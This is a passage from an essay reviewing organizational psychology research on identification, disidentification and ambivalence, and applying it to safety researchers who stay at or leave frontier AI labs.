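Likewise, a safety researcher who comes to see a frontier lab as an opponent need not identify with a rival lab or with the activists who protest outside. Moving to a rival also doesn't show that a researcher has disidentified with the first lab. In *The Dangers of Disgruntled Ex-Employees*, Pazzaglia, Sonpar and Flynn studied a saying in professional soccer, the "Immutable Law of the Ex", according to which players do unusually well against their former teams. A player who scores against a former club may be taking revenge, but scoring is also part of the player's job at the new club.

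### From outsiders to former employees

None of the survey's disidentifiers belonged to the NRA, most seem to have known it from a distance, and they presumably risked little by criticizing it. A researcher who has resigned from an AI lab has spent months or years inside, has friends who still work there, and may lose some of those friendships or a future job by criticizing the lab publicly. A finding from the survey therefore applies to former lab researchers only if its explanation doesn't depend on the critic's distance from the organization.

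Insiders know what the organization rewards and what it only claims to value, so a conflict between its values and their own should be at least as clear to them as it was to the people in Atlanta. Insiders also seem as likely as outsiders to object first to a practice and later to the whole company, as people did with Denny's.

People who have left an organization should fear being associated with it more than outsiders do. Someone who never joined the NRA can simply say so, but a former lab employee has the company's name on their résumé and can at most explain that they left and why. This gives former employees a reason that outsiders don't have to state the separation publicly and repeatedly. No study in this group tested that, but it follows fairly directly from the motives Elsbach and Bhattacharya proposed.

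The finding about personal experience is the most likely to reverse. In the NRA studies, people who disidentified tended to rely on a stereotype, but someone who has left a company knows too many individual colleagues to think that everyone there is the same. If Elsbach's remark about complex understanding applies here, many people who leave would oppose the company without defining themselves against it. But personal experience can also give people reasons to disidentify. Gibney's respondents disidentified more when they felt that their employer obstructed them. My guess, which could be tested, is that inside experience protects people against disidentifying with their colleagues, but much less against disidentifying with the executives who overruled them.

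The practical advice in *Us Versus Them* would fail for the same reason. Bhattacharya and Elsbach suggest that an organization can reduce disidentification by publicizing facts about itself. They report that many focus group participants would have found it hard to disidentify with the NRA if they had known it was funding rape crisis centers or women's shelters. A lab is unlikely to win back a former safety researcher by publicizing safety work that the researcher may have helped to do.

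The contrast between talk and action is hard to apply to researchers who have left a lab, because they have already acted by resigning. Talking was easier than acting for the public, but it can be harder for these researchers. Their public criticism is therefore better evidence of conviction than an outsider's, although someone can hold a strong conviction without disidentifying.

Research on former customers comes closer to the leaver's situation because these people also ended a relationship. In *A Coal in the Heart*, Johnson, Matear and Thomson (2011) used surveys and experiments to study why some people turn on brands they used to love. The more a brand had been part of a customer's sense of self, the more likely the customer was to retaliate after the relationship ended. Retaliation ranged from complaints and bad word of mouth to theft, threats and vandalism. Customers who had trusted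 the brand, felt committed to it and been satisfied with it, but had not seen it as part of who they were, were less likely to retaliate.

This matches the distinction between identification and commitment. If it holds for employers, the leavers most likely to turn against a company are those who once defined themselves through it, rather than those who merely liked working there. Such a past seems to make hostility more likely, but disidentification does not require it, since few of the disidentifiers in Atlanta can have had one.

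The researchers also found that retaliation did not require a serious failure. *When People Break Up with a Once-Loved Brand*, in strategy+business, reports that more than 450 people wrote in detail about a product they had stopped using, and that their accounts described a series of smaller disappointments more often than a dramatic turning point. The researchers advised companies to help angry customers move on, even to a competitor, because the wish to get back at the old brand should fade once they have replaced it.

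The comparison has limits. People who are angry at a brand may exaggerate how much it once meant to them, although the experiments make this less of a worry. More importantly, theft and vandalism are meant to hurt the company, while a safety researcher who criticizes a former employer may be trying to warn the public and might regret the damage. The advice about moving on could also work differently for safety researchers. Those who belong to the safety community already have another source of identity, which might make leaving easier, but the same community provides an audience that wants to hear about the former employer.

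### Whether disidentification is always harmful

Most studies of disidentification have dealt with boycotts and workplace misconduct, which mainly harm the organization. Some of the earliest researchers knew that whether these are bad overall depends on what the organization does. Bhattacharya and Elsbach wrote for campaigners as well as for companies, and their first example was a California anti-tobacco coalition that used billboards to turn people against the cigarette maker Philip Morris.

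Disidentification can also help an organization. Before the 2001 paper appeared, Elsbach argued in UC Davis' *Disassociation From Company Identity Can Foster Change* that employees have to disconnect from an old corporate identity before they can connect to a new one, and that they pass through a kind of "purgatory or limbo" in between. Elsbach's examples were the car company Saturn, which set itself apart from the problems of its parent General Motors, and the NRA, which had tried to shed a more extremist image in the mid-1990s. In both cases, people were meant to reject one aspect of an organization or its past and stay attached to the rest. A lab employee who, for example, rejects the company's earlier secrecy but supports its present leaders would be in a similar position.

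Disidentification may also benefit the person who does it. In *Enhancing Independent Workers' Thriving Through Disidentification*, Mohamed and De Stobbeleir (2023) drew on qualitative data from 69 independent workers, who have no employer to give them an identity at work. These workers built up a collection of "unwanted selves", or ideas of who and what they were not, and used it to set boundaries around their work. Mohamed and De Stobbeleir argue that this helped them thrive. They developed this model from the workers' accounts and did not test it on others, so people who were already thriving may have been clearer about what they didn't want to be.

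By 2025, several researchers thought the concept itself needed work. *The good, the unconscious, and the dynamic*, a symposium whose contributors included Elsbach, argued that scholars disagreed about what disidentification is and how it works, and had hardly studied how it changes over time. The symposium's own definition illustrates the disagreement. It requires only a perceived sense of separation, so not identifying as a smoker counts, whereas Elsbach and Bhattacharya's original definition also required rivalry or enmity. A former employee who feels no connection to a lab but bears it no ill will has disidentified under the symposium's definition and is neutral under the original. The number of disidentifiers a study finds among former employees could therefore vary widely depending on the definition it uses.

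The word "unconscious" in the symposium's title raises a similar difficulty. Under the 2001 definition, disidentification is a self-perception, and it is hard to see how someone could have one without being aware of it. Yet a person might avoid a former employer's products, or get annoyed when they hear its name, and sincerely deny that the company matters to them. If this is disidentification, questionnaires will miss it, because they record only what people are willing and able to report.

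The former customers' accounts suggest that disidentification can build up slowly, and the advice to help them move on assumes that it can also wear off. It doesn't always seem to wear off, though. One of the symposium's papers describes "enduring" disidentification among doctors who drive taxis after a fall in occupational status.

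## What ambivalence does to behavior and strain at work

Conroy, Henle and colleagues (2017), in *Where there is light, there is dark*, cite a meta-analysis in which employees' identification with their organization correlated on average at .41 with desirable attitudes and .29 with desirable behavior. Those averages combine people who identify wholeheartedly with people who also have serious reservations. Several studies have measured ambivalence separately to see whether identification has the same effects when people feel torn.

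### Helpful work outside the job description

Researchers call helpful work that a job doesn't require "organizational citizenship behavior". Examples include covering for an absent colleague and pointing out a flaw in another team's project. People who identify with a company have a personal reason to do such work, since they experience the company's successes as their own.

Schuh and colleagues (2016), in *Mixed feelings, mixed blessing*, tested whether ambivalence weakens that reason. In an experiment, 199 employees imagined working for a company and read a description of how they felt about it, a design that a later team reused. Identification made people more willing to do work their jobs didn't require, but this effect was significantly weaker when they were also ambivalent. The field study of 564 employees from a broad range of organizations and industries showed the same pattern.

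Schuh and colleagues found that stronger identification increased helping less among ambivalent employees than among wholehearted ones. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of identification depends on the level of ambivalence. If that holds at an AI lab, a campaign to strengthen staff's identification with the company would get less extra effort from researchers with mixed feelings than from their colleagues.

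In the field study, promotion focus (pursuing gains) and prevention focus (avoiding losses) were related differently to identification and to ambivalence, so mixed feelings about an employer may depend partly on temperament. Safety researchers' job is to prevent losses. If that job attracts people with a strong prevention focus, and that focus goes with ambivalence, some of them would feel torn at any company, however well it behaved.

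### Behavior that harms the employer

Ciampa, Schuh and colleagues (2021), in *Ambivalent identification as a moderator of the link between organizational identification*, studied harmful rather than helpful behavior. They predicted that people who identify with an employer would avoid harming it, because they would be harming part of themselves, and that ambivalence would weaken this restraint.

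In the experiment with the imaginary paint company, 228 employees read one of four descriptions of their feelings. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they might do each of seven things, including arriving late without permission, claiming hours they had not worked and taking supplies home. The table shows the average rating in each group.

| | Low ambivalence | High ambivalence |
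|---|---|---|
| Low identification | 2.55 | 2.44 |
| High identification | 1.44 | 2.00 |

Identification lowered the rating by 1.11 points among people without mixed feelings (from 2.55 to 1.44), but by only 0.44 points among people with mixed feelings (from 2.44 to 2.00). The 0.67-point difference between these drops is the interaction. A difference this large would be unlikely if ambivalence did not change the effect of identification (p = .005). The interaction accounted for about 4 percent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, compared with about 18 percent for identification.

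Ambivalence raised the rating by 0.56 points among people who identified with the company and made no significant difference among those who did not. It therefore seems to weaken a restraint more than it creates an urge to do damage. Ambivalent people who identified with the company still gave lower ratings than either group that did not identify, so a manager worried about harmful behavior has more reason to worry about employees who don't identify with the company than about ambivalent ones who do.

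An obvious weakness of the experiment is that people read how they felt and then guessed what they would do, so they may have been reporting how they think a torn employee behaves. The description for the first cell was also hard to interpret, because it told people that they did not identify with the company and that their feelings about it were "quite clear", which fits either indifference or clear dislike. Of the 114 people who read that they had no mixed feelings, 26 answered afterward that the description gave them mixed feelings, and the confusion was greater when the description also said that they did not identify with the company.

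The 198 employees surveyed reported on their own jobs, rating the same seven harmful behaviors. Among those whose ambivalence was one standard deviation below average, each extra point of identification on a seven-point scale went with a rating 0.15 points lower. Among those one standard deviation above average, it went with a rating 0.02 points higher, which is indistinguishable from zero. The interaction between identification and ambivalence explained 3 percent of the variation in harmful behavior, which is small, though Ciampa, Schuh and colleagues note that interactions in field studies often explain around 1 percent.

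About three quarters of the survey's respondents came from social networks, mostly Facebook groups, and their average age was under 29. They admitted to few of the behaviors (average rating 2.02). A single survey can't show whether identification restrains people or whether people who cut corners stop thinking of the company as theirs. But the survey and the experiment have different weaknesses and similar results, so together they make the interaction more credible than either would alone.

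The prediction had less support for behavior that harms other people at work, such as blaming a colleague for one's own mistake. The interaction was not statistically significant in the experiment (p = .073), and in the survey the model predicted this behavior no better than chance. One likely reason is that the questions about identification were about the company, and an employee can feel torn about the company but still be loyal to their team. A safety researcher who has lost patience with executives may still treat colleagues as well as before.

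All of this behavior is fairly petty, because the researchers deliberately left out sabotage and other acts that were too explicit or illegal. Their definition of harmful behavior also doesn't account for motive, so an employee who leaks a document to warn the public could count as harming the employer, as could one who steals. These results are not a sound basis for predicting leaks from an AI lab.

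### Why ambivalence might weaken identification's effects

Ciampa, Schuh and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people act on their view of themselves mainly when they are sure of it. An employee who thinks "this is my company" on Monday and doubts it on Thursday has a less reliable reason to stay late or to avoid padding a timesheet. The other is that feeling torn takes energy, which leaves less for everything else. People with conflicting impulses tend to hesitate and give up sooner.

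Neither study measured certainty or energy, so neither tested these explanations. If uncertainty is the problem, a safety researcher with settled views, such as "I believe in this lab's safety research and oppose its release schedule", might avoid most of the effects despite both identifying and disidentifying with the lab. If the conflict itself is draining, settled views would help only as far as they stopped the researcher from going over the same arguments every week. This second explanation also predicts that torn employees should be more tired, which other researchers have tested.

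### Exhaustion and depleted self-control

People who identify with their employer are often less stressed. The survey of 228 care-home workers (72 percent care assistants, 27 percent nurses) tested whether this protection weakens when people are also ambivalent, neutral or disidentified. It measured exhaustion and "ego depletion", the feeling of having used up one's self-control, so there were six possible interactions, one for each pairing of state and outcome.

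Five of the six interactions were significant. Neutral identification and disidentification each weakened the protection against both exhaustion and ego depletion. Ambivalence weakened it for exhaustion but not for ego depletion. The published abstract is confusing because it first reports reliable interactions for all three states on both outcomes and then makes this exception. An account of the research from 2018 described the interactions with ambivalence as only marginally significant, so the result for ambivalence and exhaustion is probably less secure than the other four.

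The care-home survey did not find that ambivalence changed how much identification protected workers' self-control, but that doesn't mean ambivalence was unrelated to self-control. *Ambivalent identification mediates the relationship between organizational justice and stress* (Ciampa, 2023), which later summarized the care-home results, reports that more ambivalent workers were both more exhausted and more depleted.

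The 2023 paper adds a survey of 195 staff at Italian hospitals and clinics, more than half of them doctors. Ciampa proposed that unfair treatment makes employees ambivalent and that this ambivalence strains them. Staff who saw their organization as fairer were less ambivalent (a standardized coefficient of −.41). More ambivalent staff reported more burnout from their work (.43) and from dealing with patients (.40), more physical symptoms such as headaches (.31), and more coldness toward the people they worked with (.33).

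With ambivalence in the model, fairness was not significantly related to any of the four outcomes. Ciampa concludes that ambivalence fully accounts for the relationship between unfairness and stress, but this is too strong because there was little relationship to account for. On its own, fairness correlated at only −.19 with work-related burnout and had no significant correlation with the other three outcomes. The survey also had no scale for disidentification. Ambivalence and disidentification were closely correlated at the engineering company, so some of the strain attributed to ambivalence may come from disidentification instead.

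The staff answered all the questions at the same time, so their exhaustion may have come before their mixed feelings. A doctor worn out by long shifts could easily develop mixed feelings about the hospital. Oh (2024) studied mixed emotions in general, rather than those about employers, and found effects in both directions. People with more mixed emotions had poorer well-being later on, and people with better well-being had fewer mixed emotions. The first effect held after accounting for how positive and how negative people's emotions were, which suggests that the conflict between positive and negative emotions does some harm of its own.

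A safety researcher who feels torn about a lab may be more likely to burn out, but the evidence for that comes from studies of people who care for patients. Lab researchers have other sources of strain, including the belief that their work might affect the risk of human extinction. A survey that found torn researchers were exhausted would have to separate the effects of their mixed feelings and that belief.

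### The costs of strong identification

Ambivalence goes with poorer health and reduces the benefits of identification, but it might also reduce the harms of identification. Conroy and colleagues reviewed research linking strong identification to unethical behavior, resistance to change, conflict with other people and reduced well-being. These harms arise partly because people want their own group to compare well with others, which can bias how they see it and what they will do for it.

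In the extreme case, called "over-identification", nearly all of a person's needs come to depend on belonging to the organization. Such people may suppress their own disagreement, support unethical acts and overwork. How much harm identification does depends on circumstances, such as whether the organization is under threat, and on the person's morality and other identifications. A safety researcher who also identifies with the safety community has an outside standard for judging the lab. Such a standard may be harder to keep for a researcher whose friends, savings and reputation are all tied to the company.

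"Unethical pro-organizational behavior" is wrongdoing meant to help the employer, such as exaggerating the merits of its products or hiding facts that would embarrass it. At a frontier lab, it could include leaving an alarming test result out of a public safety report. In *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)*, Luan, Zhao and colleagues pooled 67 samples with 20,957 people and examined identification as one possible cause. Ciampa, Schuh and colleagues note that some studies found more of this behavior among employees who identified strongly with their employer, while others found no significant relationship. They suggest that ambivalence could explain the disagreement, if identification leads people to lie for a company mainly when they have no doubts about it. No one in either of their studies had a chance to lie for the company, so this explanation remains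 a proposal.

Most of the evidence suggests that employees who feel attached to their organization are more willing to report wrongdoing, although they are often assumed to be reluctant. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, a systematic review of what makes people willing to blow the whistle, found that greater willingness was associated with commitment to the organization in ten studies and with trust in the organization and its management in sixteen. Committed employees may report problems because they want the organization to be better, and trusting employees because they expect managers to listen.

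One study in the review, by Somers and Casal, found that moderately committed employees were the most likely to report wrongdoing. That would fit the idea that people need enough attachment to care and enough distance to act. But it is one result against ten, and moderate commitment isn't ambivalence. Most of this research also concerns what people say they would do, and it is easier to say you would report than to risk your job by reporting.

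### Ambivalence and internal criticism

Some ambivalence could be useful, because an internal critic at a lab has to notice problems that colleagues would prefer to overlook and care enough about the company to raise them there. A researcher who only identifies with the lab might explain away a worrying result, and one who only disidentifies might not bother to argue with managers they have given up on. An ambivalent researcher has a motive both to look for faults and to fix them from inside.

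Raising an unwelcome problem is often helpful work that the job doesn't require, and Schuh and colleagues found that identification encourages such work less when people are ambivalent. *Relationship between organizational identification and employee voice*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies, found that people who identified more with their organization also showed more "voice", meaning they spoke up more with suggestions and concerns. If ambivalence weakens this effect too, ambivalent safety researchers would speak up less than wholehearted ones with the same level of identification.

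The content of safety researchers' suggestions may matter more than how often they speak up. A researcher who proposes ten improvements to a testing tool counts as having a lot of voice, but so does one who argues against releasing the lab's new model. Identification could plausibly encourage the first kind of speaking up and discourage the second, since stopping a release hurts the company in the short run. If so, when ambivalent researchers speak up less, the lab might mostly lose suggestions it could do without. The combined result for voice doesn't show whether this happens.

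The same interaction could help or hurt, depending on what identification would otherwise have led the researcher to do. Doubts about the company would help a researcher resist a request to tone down a safety report, but they would also make a researcher less willing to spend a weekend checking another team's results. Exhaustion would be a drawback of ambivalence in both cases, since a worn-out critic is less likely to persist after the first refusal. How people handle the conflict probably matters too. *When Positives and Negatives Collide* (Wu, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four strategies for coping with ambivalence, some of which are proactive.

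A lab might also get the benefits without the strain. A researcher who identifies with both the company and the safety community has a reason to help the lab and an independent standard for judging it, and need not disidentify with either. Such a person may still become torn when the two conflict, but the benefits would come from the attachment to the safety community. A study of internal critics would therefore have to measure that attachment as well as ambivalence toward the company, or it might credit one with the effects of the other.

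None of these studies tested whether ambivalent people judge risks more accurately. Mixed feelings about a lab could lead a researcher to weigh evidence on both sides, or could make their estimate of the danger swing with the latest news about the company. A study could test this by giving safety staff the test results for older AI models, with the names removed, and asking them to predict what problems appeared after release. If ambivalent staff predicted better than wholehearted colleagues with similar experience, that would support the idea that ambivalence improves risk judgment. Reporting would be harder to study by experiment, because the decision to go to a regulator or a journalist depends on what a person stands to lose, and a hypothetical scenario about a paint company can't reproduce that risk.

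## Interview and field studies of staying divided and of leaving

Researchers have had to observe people over time or interview them at length to learn how they live with a divided attachment or end one. Their subjects include Amway distributors, oil executives and former nuns, so every comparison with an AI lab below is an inference.

### How one organization produces several kinds of member

*The good, the bad, and the ambivalent* (Pratt, 2000) reports an ethnography of Amway distributors, based on close observation of them in their own setting. Distributors for Amway, a network marketing company, sell products person to person and recruit others to do the same. Because they are self-employed, the company can't supervise them as an employer would, so it relies heavily on their coming to see themselves as Amway people.

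Pratt found that Amway used two kinds of practice to get distributors to identify with it. "Sensebreaking" breaks down the meaning people find in their present lives. For example, distributors do what they call dream building, in which they picture the house or free time they want until their current life looks inadequate. "Sensegiving" supplies a new meaning, as when a mentor presents Amway as the way to get the life they pictured. Distributors identified with Amway when both practices worked. When either failed, they deidentified (lost the attachment without turning against the company), disidentified, or became ambivalent.

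A single organization that used the same practices on everyone ended up with members in very different states. If ambivalence also depends on what an organization does to its members and how well that works, temperament can't fully explain it. Other people's opinions presumably matter too. An Amway distributor's mentor might promise that the business will change her life, while her brother calls it a waste of money.

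*Ambivalence in Organizations* (Ashforth, Rogers and colleagues, 2014) describes a study by Pratt and Rosa, who found that network marketing companies encouraged recruits to avoid anyone who would "steal their dreams". The companies also deliberately recruited people whose work was likely to conflict with family life, and encouraged them to think of the work as something they did for their children. Newcomers who felt little ambivalence ended up with weak commitment. Mixed feelings are therefore not always a step toward leaving. People who choose something fully aware of its drawbacks may be more committed to it than people who never saw any.

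Safety researchers go through something similar, but with two organizations. The safety community often persuades them that AI could be catastrophic and that an ordinary career would be a poor response. A lab then offers them a job that seems to address that worry. But the community keeps offering its own interpretation of what the lab does, and few researchers would agree to avoid their friends, as Amway recruits were told to. If Pratt's account applies to safety researchers, ambivalence should be common among them even at a well-run lab.

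### Tempered radicals

Some people stay divided for years and try to make use of it. Meyerson and Scully (1995), in *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, call them "tempered radicals". Tempered radicals identify with their organization and are also committed to a cause, community or ideology at odds with its dominant culture. Meyerson and Scully drew on interviews, conversations, archival reports and their own experience, as they considered themselves tempered radicals too. The name refers to several senses of "temper", since these people are moderate, angry, and toughened like metal that has been heated and cooled.

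Meyerson and Scully describe several cases, with names changed, in *Tempered Radicalism*, a short CGO Insights briefing they wrote after the article. A Jamaican marketing executive at a cosmetics company disliked its advertisements, which portrayed Caribbean women as housekeepers and nannies. She rehearsed her objection with trusted colleagues in another department before taking it to the advertising group, and the company quickly withdrew several campaigns. At a software company, women engineers learned that administrative assistants, nearly all of them women, got no share of a bonus for meeting a deadline. The engineers objected that this was unfair, and senior managers agreed to pay the assistants, saying they had always intended to.

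Both are examples of "small wins", a term from the psychologist Karl Weick for completed changes of moderate importance. A series of them can attract allies and wear down resistance. Tempered radicals also look for sympathetic colleagues, act on their beliefs when an ordinary conversation allows it, and put objections in language the organization respects. One manager whose male colleagues kept shouting over her told them she was not going to waste her time there. In that company, appealing to efficiency worked better than complaining about manners would have.

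People on both sides may see a tempered radical as a hypocrite who tells each audience what it wants to hear. Glessmer (2025), in *Currently reading Meyerson & Scully (1995) on "Tempered radicalism"*, quotes Meyerson and Scully's reply that such a person does not have one "true" identity and another that is "staged". Many tempered radicals feel isolated, especially as they rise in the hierarchy. To escape the discomfort of being torn, some leave and others gradually become like everyone else.

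People who pursue small wins as opportunities come up may lose sight of the larger problem. For a safety researcher, this could be the most serious risk. A researcher might win an extra test before one release and a better test before the next, and so help with every release while believing that the company should slow down. Testing can be improved piece by piece, but it is hard to see how an industry-wide race could be slowed that way. Small attempts are still informative when they fail. Glessmer also quotes Meyerson and Scully on using them to test an organization's capacity for change. If a lab refuses a week's delay, it is unlikely to agree to a year's.

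The briefing was written to encourage its readers, and nearly all of its cases end well. People who tried the same tactics and were fired, or who gradually gave up, would be harder to find and less inspiring to write about. Tempered radicals also aren't necessarily ambivalent in the strict sense, since they don't have to define themselves against either the company or the cause.

Safety researchers also differ from the people in these cases in that their lab may officially share their cause. They can raise an objection more easily because they don't have to explain why safety matters, but managers can also absorb it more easily by sincerely replying that they care about safety too.

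### Avoidance, domination, compromise and holism

Tempered radicalism is one way to handle being torn. Ashforth, Rogers and colleagues reviewed many studies and sorted such responses by how much attention people give to each side of the conflict. Their review offers a framework rather than a field study, and they inferred the responses, and sometimes the ambivalence itself, from descriptions by researchers who had used other terms.

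Avoidance means paying little attention to either side of the conflict. Staff at an advertising agency who had mixed feelings about the firm mocked senior management in skits at its Christmas party. Lunchtime jokes about the end of the world could serve the same purpose at an AI lab. Avoidance does not address the cause of the conflict, but it can help people keep working when they cannot change the cause or do not have to decide anything yet.

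In domination, one side of a person's ambivalence overwhelms the other. Ombudspersons are supposed to help employees who file complaints while keeping the organization running as it is, but those in one study tended to settle into one version of the job, either helping people or finding facts. Domination is useful when someone has to choose, but people tend to favor whichever side was already stronger and then rationalize the choice.

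The suppressed side of ambivalence can also resurface. The artistic director and the administrative director of an opera company seemed inseparable for two years and never disagreed in board meetings. Then the administrative director violated the artistic director's authority, and the artistic director vilified him until the board fired him. The researchers who described the case suspected that the relationship had never been as good as it looked. If so, a sudden turn from loyalty to hostility can expose long-suppressed doubts. An employee who has never admitted a reservation about a lab may therefore be less likely to stay loyal than one who complains every month.

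People can compromise by giving each side some weight, but they can do this badly or well. Suppose a fire captain gets a call from an area known for false alarms. Sending every crew slowly is wrong whether or not there is a fire, while sending a few crews at full speed makes sense in both cases. A safety researcher who agrees to test the lab's models but refuses to help make them more capable is attempting the second kind of compromise. Other people alternate between the two sides. Staff at a Girl Scout camp, for example, acted professionally in public and mocked the organization's symbols in private. Alternating can preserve both attachments, but anyone who sees both behaviors may conclude that the person is insincere.

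Holism means fully accepting both sides at once. Some consultants employed inside a company felt attached to it as employees and detached from it as evaluators, and came to see being "outsiders within" as a strength. An organization can accept both sides even if its members can't. At a natural food cooperative, one faction cared about business, another cared about ideals, and each resisted the other's views. They met often and had to keep arguing, so neither set of values won for good. The equivalent at a lab would be a release process in which the people who want to ship a model have to respond to the people who want to wait.

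Holism is demanding and doesn't necessarily make people more comfortable, but it may improve their judgment. In experiments by Rees and colleagues, cited by Ashforth, Rogers and colleagues, emotional ambivalence made people more accurate in various judgments by making them more receptive to other people's perspectives. This is some support for the idea that a torn researcher might assess risks better than a wholehearted one, though those judgments are very different from predicting what a new AI model will do.

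Compromise and holism both require some freedom to act. Researchers who can't influence a release have only avoidance and domination left, unless they resign. The framework therefore implies that a lab partly determines how its divided employees cope by deciding how much say they get.

### BP executives after the Gulf oil spill

In the studies so far, the conflict was there from the start or built up over time, but at BP an accident caused it. In April 2010 an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, and the disaster lasted until the autumn. *Co-creating Relationship Repair* (Petriglieri, 2015) is a qualitative study of BP executives during and after the disaster. The executives began to doubt that BP's identity matched their own, and became ambivalent about the company and their roles in it. After reassessing the relationship, some came to identify with BP again, while others stopped identifying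 with it (deidentification).

The spill had threatened technical excellence and concern for the environment, two qualities the executives claimed for both BP and themselves. Executives who worked on the company's response had a chance to demonstrate both qualities with the company's backing. Only people with this kind of opportunity fully resolved their ambivalence and strongly identified with BP again. Petriglieri calls this "co-created" repair because it requires action from both the organization and the member. For the other executives, the outcome depended largely on whether information from other people supported or undermined their identification with BP.

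INSEAD Knowledge's *"Special Forces" in Recessionary Times*, which describes Petriglieri's earlier dissertation, likewise reports that employees who took part in the response were more likely to reidentify, and concludes that companies in trouble should involve staff in finding solutions. That may be right, but BP's executives weren't randomly assigned to the response. The company may have picked people it trusted, or the most attached executives may have volunteered, and such people might have recovered their loyalty anyway.

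If Petriglieri's findings about BP executives apply to AI labs, a safety researcher shaken by an incident should come to identify with the lab again more by leading the repair than by reading a reassuring memo. But Petriglieri studied whether executives repaired their relationship with BP and did not study whether BP became safer. A lab could win back a worried researcher by letting them fix one failure while the practices behind it continued. The cases also differ because an oil spill ends, whereas a researcher who objects to the race between labs may never get to work on a response to it.

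Petriglieri presents deidentification as the alternative to repairing the relationship with the organization. It leaves someone closer to neutral, so the BP executives who deidentified did not necessarily become hostile to the company. Hostility toward a former employer therefore needs some explanation beyond deidentification.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is a work of theory illustrated with cases. When an organization gets worse, its members or customers can leave, which Hirschman calls exit, or try to change it, which he calls voice. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave, but it does not necessarily make them obedient. Because loyal members stay, they have more reason to speak up, and managers listen more closely if they know these members could still leave.

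Exit can weaken voice because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The customers who would have complained most loudly had switched to trucks, and the railways could survive without their money. Internal criticism may likewise get quieter at a lab that loses its most worried safety researchers, and some managers may be relieved.

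People who stay to voice their objections can find them discounted. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign in protest. The administration tolerated a few of them as its official doubters, which eased the doubters' consciences and made their objections predictable, and so easy to discount. President Lyndon Johnson is said to have greeted one aide at a meeting as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Insiders also find the argument for staying hard to refute, because the more dangerous the policy becomes, the more important it seems for a sensible person to stay.

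Hirschman's point that public goods still affect people who stop using them bears most directly on AI. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people educated in the public schools, so they still have a stake in how good those schools are, whereas someone who stops buying a brand of toaster no longer has to care about its quality. Hirschman expected people who keep such a stake to hesitate longer before leaving and, if they did leave, to resign in protest and fight the organization from outside.

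Someone who thinks a lab may cause a global catastrophe would still believe they were at risk after resigning. Their public criticism of the lab could therefore come from concern about the danger and have nothing to do with identity. They might criticize a chemical plant next door for the same reason, even if they had never worked at the plant.

### Becoming an ex

For *Becoming an Ex* (1988), Helen Rose Fuchs Ebaugh, a sociologist and former Catholic nun, interviewed 185 people who had left important roles, including divorced people and former nuns, doctors, police officers and convicts. Ebaugh called the process of leaving "role exit" and found that it usually had four stages.

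Leaving a role begins when people first doubt things about it that they had taken for granted. A change in the organization, burnout, a disappointing relationship or a particular event can trigger these doubts. Other people's reactions matter a great deal at this stage. A friend who shares the doubt tends to strengthen it, and one who offers an innocent explanation may end it.

In the second stage, people look for alternatives, comparing their role with others at first vaguely and then seriously. They may also begin to adopt the values and habits of a group they hope to join. A doubting lab researcher could do this by spending more time with people at a nonprofit, long before applying for a job there.

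The person then reaches a turning point, when they decide to leave and usually tell others, which makes it harder to go back. Some turning points are dramatic, but others are last straws, deadlines, or excuses that give people an acceptable reason for a decision they had nearly made. Many of Ebaugh's interviewees then went through a period of emptiness, when they had left the old life but did not yet belong to a new one.

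The last stage is creating the "ex" role, which differs from never having held the role. A former nun has to decide how to dress, whom to tell and which friends to keep, and other people still treat her partly according to what she used to be. Ebaugh called people's lingering identification with a former role "role residual", or hangover identity. It tended to be stronger in people who had been deeply involved in the role.

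This helps explain how a job can stay central to someone's identity after they leave it. They acquired many of their skills, friends and opinions there, and they can't explain their present life without mentioning it. If the employer is famous, strangers bring it up too. Even people who disown the employer still define themselves in relation to it when they think of themselves as someone who left.

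The attachment that survives can also be warm. In *The Past Is Not Dead*, Eury, Kreiner and colleagues (2018) studied Penn State alumni after November 2011, when prosecutors charged Jerry Sandusky, a retired football coach at the university, with 40 counts of child sexual abuse. They analyzed a subset of the more than 25,000 communications that over 14,000 alumni sent the university in the following year. Some alumni renounced the university, and one demanded "a refund on my diploma", but most still identified with it in some form. They struggled to reconcile mostly good memories with a mostly bad present, and many blamed particular parties, such as the board of trustees or the media.

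Eury and colleagues use the term "legacy identification" for this surviving attachment, in which people continue to define themselves by an organization's ideals and values after they have left. Both former and current members can attack an organization's present leaders in the name of what it used to be. After the Catholic Church's cover-up of sexual abuse by priests came to light, a few dozen lay Catholics began meeting in a church basement, and within five months their group had 20,000 members. Their motto was "Keep the faith, change the church." Someone who leaves a lab and accuses it of betraying its mission may still believe in that mission, and may be closer to these Catholics than to people who define themselves against the NRA.

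### What to expect from divided lab employees

Pratt's and Petriglieri's findings suggest that friends will influence a researcher most when the lab gives the researcher no part in fixing a problem. After a damaging incident, researchers who work on the fix should mostly come to identify with the company again. Those left out should move toward or away from the lab along with the people around them, and for members of the safety community that will often be away. If researchers with a real say in the response resigned as often as everyone else, it would count against this prediction.

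Ebaugh's stages imply that the process of leaving often starts before the event named in a resignation letter. The doubts may be years older, and the event may be a last straw or an excuse. Even if a lab reversed the decision a leaver complained about, the leaver might therefore not want to return.

Hirschman and Ebaugh both give reasons to expect public criticism from some leavers, and their explanations could be tested against each other. If, as Hirschman's account suggests, leavers speak out because they are still exposed to the danger, their attention should move to whichever lab seems most dangerous. If, as Ebaugh's suggests, they speak out because the old role is still part of who they are, they should keep returning to their former employer even when another lab is the greater threat. Former employees may also focus on their old lab because they know it best, so a fair test would have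 to look at how they respond to new events that insiders and outsiders can see equally well.

All these predictions warrant only modest confidence. Pratt's distributors belonged to one company, and Petriglieri's executives lived through one disaster. Ebaugh's sample was larger, but it consisted of people who had already left. Knowing they had left, they may have remembered an ordinary bad week as a first doubt. The sample excluded people who had the same doubts and stayed, so the stages can't show what share of doubters eventually leave. Penn State alumni wrote their messages at the time, which avoids the problem of memory, but alumni who no longer cared had no reason to write.

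The settings differ from AI labs in ways that could change the outcome. BP's executives had more authority than most researchers do. A nun who left her convent usually had to build a new life with little money and few contacts, whereas a safety researcher may have savings, a sought-after skill and offers from rival labs. That should shorten the search for alternatives and ease the empty period afterward. It could also let a researcher change employers before working out what the old one had meant to them.

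## What safety researchers say while still employed

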